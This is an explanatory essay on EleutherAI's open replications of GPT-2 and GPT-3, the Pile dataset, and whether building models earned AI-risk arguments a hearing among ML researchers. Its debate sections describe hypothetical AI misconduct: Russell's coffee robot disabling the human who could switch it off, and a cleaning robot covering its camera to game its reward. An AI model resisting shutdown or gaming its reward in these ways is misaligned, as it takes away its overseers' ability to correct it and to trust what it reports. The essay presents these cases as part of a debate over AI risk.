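# EleutherAI's Open Copy of GPT-3 and Whether It Won AI Safety a Hearing Among Machine Learning Researchers

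## What writers on AI risk had and had not achieved with ML researchers by 2020

EleutherAI is a research group that began in July 2020 on a Discord chat server, where volunteers wanted to build an open version of GPT-3. OpenAI had described GPT-3, a language model, two months earlier and kept it on its own machines. By February 2022 the volunteers had released the Pile, a large collection of training text, and a series of models (GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B) that anyone could download. Several founders also feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. People had been writing about this possibility, known as AI risk, for some twenty years before EleutherAI existed. One founder, Connor Leahy, later said that building models had given the group "street cred" with machine learning (ML) researchers who ignored essays on AI risk.

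The remark rests on the premise that the essays had achieved nothing. This is about half right, and what one can credit EleutherAI with depends a good deal on which half.

### Language models, GPT-3 and the alignment problem

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. The pieces are tokens, each somewhere between a single character and a word. Given the tokens so far, the network returns a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, also called parameters, so as to make this sum small over a huge body of text:

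$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$, so the sum shrinks as the network gives more probability to what people wrote. The network produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next token and adding it to the end.

GPT-3 was such a network at a size nobody had tried. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave it 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type and over a hundred times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, which had much the same design. The surprise was what it could do without further training. A user could put a few worked examples of a task into the prompt, and the model would often do the next one correctly with its weights unchanged. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with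 several, and the last figure matched or beat systems that others had tuned for the job. Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes of the model, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and on most tasks performance rose fairly smoothly with size. (This is what people mean by scaling: more parameters, data and computation, and a better model at the end.)

OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights. In June 2020 it opened a private beta in which approved users sent text to the company's servers and got text back (OpenAI 2020). It said that the revenue would pay for research, that few outsiders could afford to run models this large, and that a company can cut off someone who misuses a service but cannot recall a published model. In September OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft. Academics could apply for access, but tens of thousands of people applied for what OpenAI called a very limited number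 of places. These restrictions went against the habits of the field. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, calls open sharing "routine and expected".

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend, and the formula above contains a small case of it. The sum weights every token equally, but people mind a wrong age for a person far more than a misplaced preposition. A participant gave this example at a meeting on GPT-3 that OpenAI and Stanford held in October 2020, which *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarizes. A mismatch this small produces bad text. Writers on AI risk are concerned with a more serious one, in which a system that plans better than its makers pursues an objective slightly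 different from theirs and they can no longer stop it.

### How the argument travelled

The most prolific of these writers was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is self-taught and never went to university. His essays, most of them on how to reason well, drew a following that calls itself the rationalist community. The institute he co-founded in 2000, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), restated some of the worries about AI as mathematical problems. Its researchers studied, for instance, how an ideal agent should handle uncertainty about logical facts, and how to specify a goal that gives the agent no reason to resist being switched off. Little of this work involved neural networks, so curious ML researchers had no experiments to run. In late 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private by default. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom reached many more readers with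 his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and public figures such as Elon Musk and Bill Gates voiced similar concerns.

The central argument for AI risk is called instrumental convergence. Whatever final goal a capable agent has, it will usually achieve it better by staying switched on and gathering resources, so these become subgoals even if nobody specifies them.

Writers on AI risk could be well known without having their arguments weighed. In *Book Review*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2019) praised Tom Chivers's book about the rationalists as nearly the only outsider's account that judged their ideas as true or false rather than as quirky or offensive. Aaronson was writing about outsiders in general, so this is indirect evidence about ML researchers, but it shows one way an argument can go unheard, which is that people discuss those who hold it instead.

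Andrew Ng gave the best-known dismissal. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an early 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he spoke for "those of us shipping AI technology" and compared work on evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. He said it might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but there was nothing productive to do about it now. Fortune (2016) reported that a year later Ng told a conference he did not object to committees on the question but did not want to sit on one.

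Ng's appeal to "those of us" who ship things leans on credentials, but he also gave a reason. Translation programs of the time had been trained on far more parallel Chinese and English text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people do. He concluded that human-level AI needed quite different algorithms. His argument addresses when such a system might arrive, but not what would happen once it existed. It also depends on a forecast of technical progress, which is one reason a jump like GPT-3 could reopen the question.

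### The coffee robot

In September 2019, Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Facebook and a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador gave a fuller answer in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, written for Scientific American. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because human evolution happened to link the two. Orangutans are clever and mostly solitary, and the females don't seek dominance. LeCun and Zador reasoned that a machine that never went through natural selection has no survival instinct, and so no wish to take over.

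Anyone familiar with instrumental convergence would say that this misses the point, and readers told LeCun so in the comments under his post about the article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, put the objection in mathematical form.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching the coffee and nothing for anything else, and there is a probability $p$ that a human switches it off on the way. Its expected reward is $1 - p$. If it also has a button that disables the human, pressing it raises the expected reward to 1. Pressing the button is therefore the best policy for any $p$ above zero, even if nobody built fear or ambition into the robot.

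Zador replied that attacking humans is dangerous because they retaliate, which amounts to adding a term to the calculation. If pressing the button carries a probability $r$ that humans destroy the robot before it delivers, pressing is worthwhile only when $r$ is smaller than $p$, and Zador thought such cases extremely rare. LeCun objected mainly to the set-up. He argued that nobody competent would leave the terms that forbid harming people out of the objective, and that anyone who did could add them later, as Facebook had done when it stopped maximising clicks. Russell used the same example against him, replying that Facebook's engineers had given a very powerful platform the wrong objective and had found out only afterwards.

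Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, mediated. He thought they disagreed about how sure one has to be. To him, LeCun and Zador seemed content with a 99.9% chance that people could fix misaligned objectives, but Russell was not, because humanity was at stake. Nobody changed position much. Zador granted that alignment was important and unsolved, but called killer robots a distraction. LeCun thought they were arguing about the sex of angels until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for such a machine.

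The argument got a hearing here, since three eminent AI researchers and a neuroscientist publicly examined it premise by premise ten months before EleutherAI began. One detail in the thread supports Leahy's side, though. A commenter named Elliot Olds raised the objection first, in plain words, and complained that LeCun had never addressed it. LeCun replied at length only after Bengio asked what he made of "Stuart Russell's point". A single comment thread can't establish much, and LeCun also had a grievance to air, because Russell had criticised him by name in Vanity Fair. Still, this is what one would expect if the argument needed a speaker with credibility, meaning someone the audience already trusted before weighing what they said.

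### The intermediaries

Russell is the clearest case of a senior researcher who took the essayists seriously. The 2009 edition of his textbook discussed Yudkowsky's work, and his book *Human Compatible* (2019) made the case for AI risk to a general audience. Another was Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who had made an ethics board a condition of its sale to Google, according to the Splinter article that included Ng's dismissal.

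In January 2015 an open letter carried the concern further into the field. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on large-scale risks, published it to call for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Russell was one of the people behind it, and an attached list of research priorities cited both Bostrom and MIRI. Thousands of people signed, many of them AI researchers. But signing committed them to little, since the text was mild and did not mention extinction. Even LeCun signed, so the signatures don't show how many researchers had come to worry about AI risk. A journalist writing on Slashdot as malachiorion (2015) spoke with the institute and a researcher who had contributed, then complained in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI* that reporters were misrepresenting the letter's purpose.

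"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) is better evidence. Its authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and one of them, Paul Christiano, had been writing about alignment for years. The paper restated worries that had circulated in essays as faults in ordinary ML systems. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may learn to cover its camera, and a robot in a hurry may knock over a vase because its objective doesn't mention the vase. The paper listed five such problems, suggested experiments for each, and said that people could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios. ML researchers could work on these problems without holding any view about superintelligence, and a number of them did.

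By 2020, the essays on AI risk had won some attention from ML researchers, mostly through people with ML credentials who restated the arguments in the field's terms. These restatements conveyed the research problem much better than the claim that the problem might kill everyone.

### What was missing

The GPT-3 paper did not discuss loss of control over a future system, although some of the people who built the model knew that argument well. Dario Amodei, the first author of "Concrete Problems", is also an author of the GPT-3 paper. Brown and colleagues wrote instead about misuse, bias and, briefly, energy. They had watched online forums for signs that fraudsters and propagandists were taking up language models, and they found that for 83% of 388 occupations the model was more likely to continue with a male word than a female one. One can defend the choice, because GPT-3 could do these harms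 in 2020, but a language-model researcher who read the paper would not have learned from it that anyone connected such models with catastrophe.

The October meeting gives the same impression. The account by Tamkin and colleagues has a section on alignment, which covers factual accuracy, robustness to misleading inputs, and the difficulty of saying whose values count. One participant called GPT-3 the first system for which it wasn't "a dumb thing to ask" whether it was AGI, an AI with the general abilities of a person. Nobody in the account asks what would follow if GPT-3 were AGI, though it summarizes a confidential discussion and may have left the question out. These researchers knew the word "alignment", but either they had not come across the argument that made it urgent or they did not think it worth writing down.

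One exception was the alignment research of Christiano and colleagues, though they were only one team, at OpenAI, the company that controlled GPT-3. They had trained a model to predict which summaries of a text people would prefer, then used its predictions as a reward to tune a language model. People preferred the tuned model's summaries to ones written by humans.

Part of the trouble was the argument itself. The coffee robot has a goal and acts on the world, while a language model continues a text, and it was not obvious in 2020 that reasoning about one applied to the other. In 2021 the podcaster Jim Rutt suggested to Leahy that GPT-3 did not look likely to destroy anything (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Currents 033*). Leahy agreed, and said misinformation and bias were real problems but would not end humanity. He was worried about later systems, and gave a 10 to 30% chance that the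 first AI able to transform the world would simply be a very large model of this kind. If so, GPT-3 was a lucky find, because it was similar enough to the dangerous system to be worth studying but too weak to do much harm while people experimented on it.

The other obstacle was access. Leahy told Rutt that the behaviour he wanted to study did not show up properly in smaller models, and that some methods require computing gradients through the network, which nobody can do by sending text to a server. In the summer of 2020, an outsider who accepted the whole argument might be able to send GPT-3 questions but could not examine its internals.

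Opinions of GPT-3 were divided. The headline of one press report that summer, *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*, also called the model "completely mindless". In a joking history of their first year, EleutherAI's members remembered everyone else in ML as unimpressed. The October meeting shows that this was an overstatement, but their account does show how they saw their own position.

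### The founders

They had little reputation to draw on. Connor Leahy studied computer science at the Technical University of Munich from 2017 to 2020, according to Imagination in Action's *Connor Leahy*, a conference biography that mentions no degree. He was working for Aleph Alpha, a young German AI company. In the conversation with Rutt he traced the ideas behind alignment to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, so he came to the subject through the writers whose reception is at issue here. He had also been briefly notorious in 2019 for trying to copy GPT-2 and threatening to release the result.

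Less is known about the backgrounds of Sid Black and Leo Gao. *Sid Black*, a page on the site of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, lists nothing in his career before EleutherAI. Gao's training is also poorly documented, though his part in the founding is not. According to EleutherAI, when Leahy posted a link to a new paper on training very large models and proposed giving OpenAI a run for its money, Gao answered "this but unironically". The people who joined them had similar backgrounds. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields.

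But Leahy could already get an audience. On 2 November 2020 the video programme Machine Learning Street Talk published a two-hour discussion with him about alignment. *Connor Leahy (EleutherAI/GPT-J) interview transcripts* (Thompson, 2023) preserves the contents list, which runs from instrumental convergence to the problem of building a stop button that an AI will not resist. EleutherAI was four months old and had released nothing. His earlier involvement with GPT-2 may have helped, and a friendly programme with an interest in the subject is very different from the average language-model laboratory, but the discussion shows that not every conversation required a model people could download.

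### Three steps of a hearing

"Winning a hearing" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about EleutherAI comes from switching between these meanings. In the weakest sense, a researcher reads or listens to the argument but may then do nothing about it. Invitations and audiences are evidence of this, as with Leahy's two hours on Machine Learning Street Talk.

Answering an argument takes more than listening to it. The researcher has to say which premise is wrong, or what follows if it is right, and address the argument rather than the person making it. LeCun did this in 2019 without conceding anything. A full hearing requires researchers to listen and answer, but they don't have to agree.

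A hearing may lead to changed minds, meaning that researchers view the risk differently or start to work on different problems. This is the step that surveys of ML researchers can detect, but it is also the hardest to attribute to any one cause, because people who change their minds about AI have usually also been following developments in AI itself.

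## The 2019 copy of GPT-2: a hearing won by a model that did not work well

Leahy first got the attention of well-known AI researchers in June 2019, a year before EleutherAI existed, when he announced that he would publish a copy of GPT-2, which OpenAI was holding back. Someone who can publish a model has usually also built a good one, so it is hard to tell which of the two gets people to listen. Leahy's case helps separate them, because he was able to publish a model but it turned out to be bad.

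### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the text of 8 million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's February 2019 announcement, listed the misuses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. OpenAI therefore published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and called the decision an experiment. It knew that some researchers could copy the large model, but it hoped that few would do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss what to publish.

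In May OpenAI named the approach "staged release". The company would publish a family of models from smallest to largest, studying how people used each one before releasing the next. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

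The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described academics who worked on language as largely negative about OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. These academics said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it back for publicity. Six months later, MIT Technology Review (2019) described a field still split between people who thought the decision was a smart precaution and people who thought it was a stunt.

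Shevlane, who interviewed members of the AI research community about these events, attributes part of the hostility to competition for credit among researchers. A model is often risky because it has a new and powerful ability, which also makes it an achievement, so a laboratory that warns about its own work sounds boastful. Many researchers ended up arguing about OpenAI's motives, much as outsiders had argued about the rationalists, instead of about what a text generator might do.

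### A copy made on donated processors

Leahy was suspicious too. He had admired OpenAI, but he told Shevlane that he now saw "a big entity that's hoarding information" out of greed. He thought of himself as a hacker, and OpenAI's warnings had made GPT-2 more attractive to him. He said an established researcher might have avoided a model with that reputation, but for him "it was much cooler to do something scary".

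In his post *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy wrote that he had taught himself machine learning in his free time and had never used a transformer, the type of network used in GPT-2. OpenAI had published code for the model's structure, which he estimated was about 80% of what he needed. He wrote the rest, collected his own training text by following links from Reddit as OpenAI had done, and spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project, mostly in April and May.

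Computation was the expensive part, and Google gave it to Leahy through a programme that lent researchers TPUs, processors the company designs for neural networks. The first TPUs he got had too little memory for a model of this size, and he had more or less given up when the programme's staff wrote to ask how he was finding the hardware. He told them what he had been attempting and that it would take a full "pod" of linked TPUs, and they offered him one. He told Shevlane that he read the email in a lecture and nearly fell off his chair. He estimated that the computing time was worth around $43,000.

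Leahy guessed that somebody at Google found it all funny. Aaron Gokaslan, a Brown University student who later got the same help, gave Shevlane a commercial explanation. Code for training a model this large has to suit a particular kind of processor, so if the first public copies of GPT-2 ran on TPUs, anyone who built on them would probably rent TPUs too.

On 6 June Leahy published the technical post and a long essay defending his plan to release the full model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". His code and two smaller models were already public.

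### Two arguments against release

The essay spread far beyond AI research, and a Spanish website about pregnancy was among those that objected. Leahy thought most people who responded favoured release. Rowan Zellers was the lead author of Grover, a similar model built to generate and detect fake news. Zellers shared the post and argued that staged release looked weak if an undergraduate could defeat it.

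Leahy had also emailed OpenAI. By the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, and some of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark went into more detail about misuse than OpenAI had in public, using the Russian disinformation campaign around the annexation of Crimea as an example. Leahy liked him and came away more worried about the harms, but he still planned to publish.

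Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, who conceded most of what Leahy believed and said that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm. Shlegeris was more concerned with how AI researchers would behave when somebody built a system that really was dangerous. He argued that if laboratories expect rivals to publish at once and colleagues to mock any delay, they will rush, and they may not have time to make the system safe. OpenAI had tried waiting with a model where a mistake would do little harm. If a student released a copy within months, the next laboratory would have less reason to wait.

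This changed Leahy's mind immediately. He told Shevlane that he did not want to become the "famous case" of the first person to break such a norm, and that the existing rule was "publish everything or we will make fun of you". On 13 June he announced in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would not release the model. Solaiman and colleagues recorded his change of mind in a footnote in OpenAI's report.

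Clark's argument assumes that the model is good enough to misuse, while Shlegeris's requires only that people believe it is dangerous. This difference soon mattered in practice.

### What the scores showed

Researchers commonly test a language model by measuring how well it predicts text that it did not see in training. The usual measure is perplexity. One takes $L$, the same sum that training tries to make small, computes it on the test text, divides by the number of words $N$ and takes the exponential:

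$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/N}$$

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20, so a lower perplexity is better. Leahy's *Addendum*, which he published on the same day as his reversal, gave results for GPT-2 and his copy on three standard tests. WikiText-2 consists of Wikipedia articles, and the Penn Treebank (PTB) is mostly newspaper text. In LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage when a person would need at least 50 tokens of context to guess it. The table adds two rows from *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2.

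| Model | WikiText-2 | LAMBADA | PTB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 18.67 | 8.63 | 36.51 |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 29.41 | 35.13 | 65.85 |
| Best result before GPT-2 | 39.14 | 99.8 | 46.54 |
| Leahy's copy, 1.5 billion parameters | 43.79 | 109.47 | 202.29 |

The copy did worse on all three tests than a GPT-2 a twelfth of its size that had been public since February. On LAMBADA, the large GPT-2 typically gave the right word a probability of about 12%, and the copy gave it less than 1%. Radford and colleagues report slightly different figures for the large GPT-2 (18.34 and 35.76 on the first and last tests), but the differences are too small to affect the comparison.

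Leahy had not known this when he made his announcement. He admitted in the *Addendum* that he had let his training and test data mix, which makes a test unreliable because a model can do well on text it memorized during training. He had also used measures whose mathematics he did not understand. The writing samples he had posted came from a model about halfway through its training, and he had never properly assessed the finished one. Because his hardware matched OpenAI's and his code was as close to the paper as he could get, he had assumed that the results would match too. He wrote that he had lost his nerve when he saw what he seemed to have made, and had "acted rashly".

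OpenAI helped him get the correct scores. Zellers, who knew from Grover what such a project involves, thought Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little data and probably some wrong settings. He thought another month and more money would have fixed the model. That is quite generous, but a few bad settings can often make a correctly designed large network perform badly.

The poor scores removed most of Clark's case against release. Leahy still withheld the model, partly because someone might save computing time by training it further, and partly because publishing it would undermine what he had just written about norms. Only Shlegeris's argument can explain much of that decision. Leahy put his copy online in November, a week after OpenAI published the original GPT-2.

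### The copy that worked

On 22 August 2019, two master's students at Brown, Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did what Leahy had threatened to do and put a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 online for anyone to download. *OpenGPT-2* reports perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests, and Shevlane judges the copy slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the second largest. Neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted the code for Grover and estimated that one training run cost about $50,000. Google again donated the computing time, but its staff asked the students to release the model quietly because Leahy's announcement had drawn too much attention.

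They had two reasons for publishing. OpenAI's policy relied on the model being hard to copy, and they had shown that it wasn't. They also thought that the best tools for detecting machine-written text were models of the same kind, so withholding those models made detection harder. Leahy did not have to answer this second point in his talk with Shlegeris. It is a reasonable point, but it concerns the harm done by GPT-2 and doesn't address the question of norms.

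Before the release, the two students had tried several times to ask the researchers behind GPT-2 how they had built and tested it, but got no reply. Leahy, whose model was much worse, was talking to some of the same people within a day. The comparison has limits, because the students were asking for details that OpenAI had a reason to keep to itself, and emails go unanswered for many reasons. Leahy had also set a date for releasing his model, while the students never told OpenAI's policy team that they meant to publish. As far as OpenAI knew, they only had technical questions.

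Staged release did not last much longer. In September the software company Salesforce published a model slightly larger than GPT-2, and in November OpenAI released the original, saying it had kept to its plan even though others had published larger models. An OpenAI employee admitted to Shevlane that the copies had contributed to the decision. Shevlane nonetheless calls the policy a partial success. It delayed the public appearance of such a model by four to seven months, and several companies followed it, including AI21 Labs, which said openly that it thought the danger overrated. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended staged release four years later.

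### Skill and the power to release

An expert might take a call from an unknown student because the student has done work that makes his opinions on the subject worth hearing, or because the student may be about to do something the expert would like to prevent. The first reason gives the student credibility and the second gives him bargaining power, which people can easily mistake for credibility because both get him meetings with experts.

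OpenAI's call with Leahy looks mostly like the second kind. At the time, the only evidence about his large model was his own faulty testing and some samples. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so he was not a special case. Shlegeris reportedly said afterwards that he would not have talked to Leahy if Leahy had not announced his plan in public.

Leahy's skill still played some part in winning the hearing. Nobody would have bothered with his threat if he had seemed unable to carry it out, and his public code and smaller models suggested that he could. Zellers respected the work even after the scores were known. He was a language researcher who thought OpenAI's caution was misplaced, which put him much closer to the audience that writers on AI risk had failed to reach.

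Leahy was defending the release of a model he had built to people who already took the dangers of AI seriously, not explaining AI risk to sceptical ML researchers. They answered him on the merits, so he got a full hearing on that question. A researcher at MIRI, the institute most associated with the essays, made the argument from AI risk and persuaded him without using a model to support it. Leahy already admired MIRI, so he was an easy audience, but the episode fits badly with his later view that models made headway and essays did not.

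Bargaining power of this kind doesn't last. Leahy lost his once the Brown students had published, and the cost of copying kept falling. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. A reputation for skill can last much longer, but only if the work proves sound when others inspect it. In 2023 critics of Leahy's next organisation still cited the mixed data and the half-trained model as signs of carelessness, although they credited him with admitting his mistakes.

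EleutherAI later published its models, and by 2021 Leahy was arguing that doing so would help alignment research. Once a model is public, nobody has any reason to bargain with its makers over it. If ML researchers listened to EleutherAI because they used GPT-J or admired how the group had built it, they were giving it ordinary credibility, which Leahy could hope would extend to other subjects such as AI risk. The attention EleutherAI got earlier, while it was only promising to copy GPT-3, is harder to explain. Leahy appeared on Machine Learning Street Talk for two hours during that period, in November 2020, when his best-known work was still a bad copy of GPT-2 that he had decided not to release.

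## How a Discord server built the Pile, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B

Leahy's copy of GPT-2 was a poor model, but making it had given him access to Google's TPUs, and EleutherAI started with that access. In July 2020 he and a few others were discussing large models so much on someone else's Discord server that they set up their own, which they called LibreAI. A member known as goolulusaurs suggested the name EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty. By EleutherAI's own account, they did not expect to get very far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had nothing better to do.

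Two years later, in the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, a podcast interview, Leahy said that building a large language model takes data, engineering and computation. He guessed that in 2020 only a few dozen people had the engineering skills, all of them inside large companies, and he called computation the biggest bottleneck. Collecting text was tedious but didn't require a supercomputer, and the volunteers finished the dataset first.

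### The Pile

OpenAI had described GPT-3's training text only in outline and had not released it. The obvious substitute was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages going back to 2008, which supplied most of the text for most large language models. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) argued against using it alone because much of it is junk, such as menus, page footers and login prompts. They also cited evidence that a model copes better with new kinds of writing if it is trained on many kinds, and even good web pages offer limited variety.

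They therefore combined 22 sources into 825 GiB of text (a GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes). The table lists the eight sources that are weighted most heavily in training, plus Wikipedia.

| Source | Size (GiB) | Passes | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 227 | 1 | 18.1% |
| Biomedical papers (PubMed Central) | 90 | 2 | 14.4% |
| Books (Books3) | 101 | 1.5 | 12.1% |
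| Pages that Reddit users linked to (OpenWebText2) | 63 | 2 | 10.0% |
| Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 56 | 2 | 9.0% |
| Computer code (GitHub) | 95 | 1 | 7.6% |
| Court opinions (FreeLaw) | 51 | 1.5 | 6.1% |
| Questions and answers (Stack Exchange) | 32 | 2 | 5.1% |
| English Wikipedia | 6 | 3 | 1.5% |
| Thirteen others | 103 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 16.1% |

"Passes" are the number of times a source appears in one run through the whole Pile. The biomedical papers come to 90 GiB, so two passes make 180 GiB, or 14.4% of the weighted total of 1,254 GiB. Gao and colleagues chose these weights by judgement. They thought academic writing was the best text they had, and they wanted the small sources to make some difference.

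To clean the web pages, the volunteers went back to the original HTML and ran a program that discards anything that doesn't look like running prose. Most earlier projects had used the plain text that Common Crawl extracts from each page, with the menus still in it. The volunteers then trained a simple classifier to tell ordinary Common Crawl pages from pages in OpenWebText2, which Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The more a page looked like those in OpenWebText2, the more likely they were to keep it, and they kept about 24% overall. They relied on user ratings for other sources too, keeping code only from GitHub projects with more than 100 stars and Stack Exchange answers only if they had at least three upvotes.

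The group also had to find duplicate documents, and comparing every document with every other would have taken several hundred thousand years. Laurence Golding, a web developer who had joined through a Reddit post, instead used a method that gives each document a short fingerprint, so that similar documents are likely to match and only the matches need comparing. The first attempt on the web pages corrupted its database about three-quarters of the way through. The job eventually ran for several days in the memory of one large machine. About a quarter of the documents in the two web collections were duplicates.

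The volunteers left out the record of debates in the US Congress because it contained a lot of extreme racism, and they dropped a site of erotic fiction they had already processed. They kept Books3, a collection of pirated books copied from a private file-sharing site, which made up an eighth of the training text. Gao and colleagues disclosed the lack of permission in a table showing which sources had their authors' consent, and argued that American copyright law allowed their use of the material. This disclosure was unusually candid for a training set of the period.

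The Pile paper has twelve authors, and its appendix lists what each of them did. Leo Gao led the project and wrote the main code. Stella Biderman, a mathematician who had joined in EleutherAI's first summer, coordinated it and ran the analysis and documentation. Most of the others took a source or two each: Travis Hoppe handled the court opinions and medical abstracts, Charles Foster the patents, and Anish Thite the Hacker News comments. A dataset suits volunteers because one person can turn patents into plain text without waiting for the person handling court opinions, and the others can carry on if someone leaves. The paper went online on New Year's Day 2021, and anyone could download the data.

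### Bits per byte, and whether the mixture helped

Perplexity, the measure that exposed the faults in Leahy's GPT-2, has a drawback when one compares models from different laboratories. It depends on how a model cuts text into tokens, and models do this differently. Gao and colleagues preferred to count bits per byte:

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{L_T}{L_B} \cdot \frac{\ell}{\ln 2}$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's average loss per token, $L_T$ is the number of tokens in the text and $L_B$ is the number of bytes. Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts natural logarithms into bits.

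Take 1,000 bytes of the Pile, which is roughly 1,000 characters. GPT-2's method cuts this into about 293 tokens. If a model has an average loss of 2 per token, its perplexity is $e^2$, or about 7.4. Its total loss is 586, which is 846 bits, so it scores 0.85 bits per byte. Now suppose a second model predicts the same text exactly as well but uses longer tokens, 250 of them instead of 293. The total loss is still 586, but the loss per token is now 2.34 and the perplexity is 10.4. By perplexity the second model looks much worse, while in bits per byte the two are equal. (Plain text takes up 8 bits per byte, so a score of 0.85 also means that one could in principle use the model to compress the text to about a tenth of its size.)

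On this measure, the largest GPT-3 scored 0.72 on the Pile and the largest GPT-2 scored 1.05. OpenAI gave the volunteers free credits to run the test on GPT-3. The volunteers had also used GPT-3 to suggest search terms when they were collecting YouTube subtitles for the Pile.

To test whether the mixture was worth the effort, Gao and colleagues trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models of the same design on about 40 GB of text each. One model was trained on the Pile, another on unfiltered Common Crawl, and the third on CC-100, a cleaned-up version of Common Crawl. Lower is better in the first two columns.

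| Training text | Pile test (bits per byte) | WikiText (perplexity) | LAMBADA (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 0.94 | 5.59 | 50.1% |
| CC-100 | 1.33 | 8.27 | 49.7% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl | 1.13 | 11.75 | 43.8% |

The first column favors the model trained on the Pile, since it is tested on the same kind of text. WikiText is a fairer test, though the Pile does contain Wikipedia (Gao and colleagues removed the overlapping passages). On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess a passage's last word, the Pile model did no better than the CC-100 model. So training on the Pile taught models a good deal more about science, law and code without making them worse at ordinary prose. That is roughly what one would hope for, though it is not a general improvement. Oddly, the CC-100 model did worse on the Pile than the model trained on raw web pages. Gao and colleagues suspected CC-100's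 filter, which had removed pages that were too unlike Wikipedia.

### GPT-Neo

The first models ran on TPUs that Google lent through its research programme, which committed the volunteers to Mesh TensorFlow, a library they came to loathe. A network with billions of weights does not fit on one chip, so it has to be divided among several. In Mesh TensorFlow, the programmer names each dimension of the data, such as the number of passages or the width of a layer, and states which dimensions to split across a grid of chips. The library then works out what the chips have to send each other. It was obscure and badly documented, and Sid Black, who did much of the work, wrote in the project channel, in capitals, that he hated it.

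The volunteers trained two models on the Pile, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The larger was a sixty-fifth the size of GPT-3. They regarded both as practice for a far larger model and more or less forgot about them. The finished weights sat on their hard drives for months before the group released them as GPT-Neo on 21 March 2021.

The volunteers had thought nobody would care about models this small, so the response surprised them. Wired ran an article headlined "This AI Can Generate Convincing Text—and Anyone Can Use It", and by July people had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, although one person or automated script can account for many downloads. The volunteers saw the reaction as the moment when they had proved themselves.

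By then the team had already worked out that Google's TPU allowance, though generous, was not enough to reach GPT-3, because training a model of that size would take at least two years. VentureBeat reported this in early 2021, in the first mainstream article about the group.

### The agreement with CoreWeave

CoreWeave was an American cryptocurrency miner that had started renting out its graphics processors (GPUs), the other kind of chip that people use to train neural networks. It approached EleutherAI around Christmas 2020, and Biderman announced the deal on the server on 2 January, the day after the Pile came out. CoreWeave would provide the GPUs to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. In return, EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave "very loudly", distil the finished model (train a smaller one, cheaper to run, to imitate it), and publish the weights for anyone to use. Neither side would pay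 the other.

Biderman pointed out that they had been planning to do the last two things anyway. CoreWeave wanted an open model that its customers could run on its machines, and according to Biderman it liked the idea of breaking Microsoft's monopoly. Leahy described the exchange a little differently in his interview with the Open Source Initiative, saying that the volunteers helped the company test and debug new hardware. The trade made sense for both sides. CoreWeave, then a young cloud company, got skilled testers, publicity and a product to offer when engineers who could do this work were scarce and expensive.

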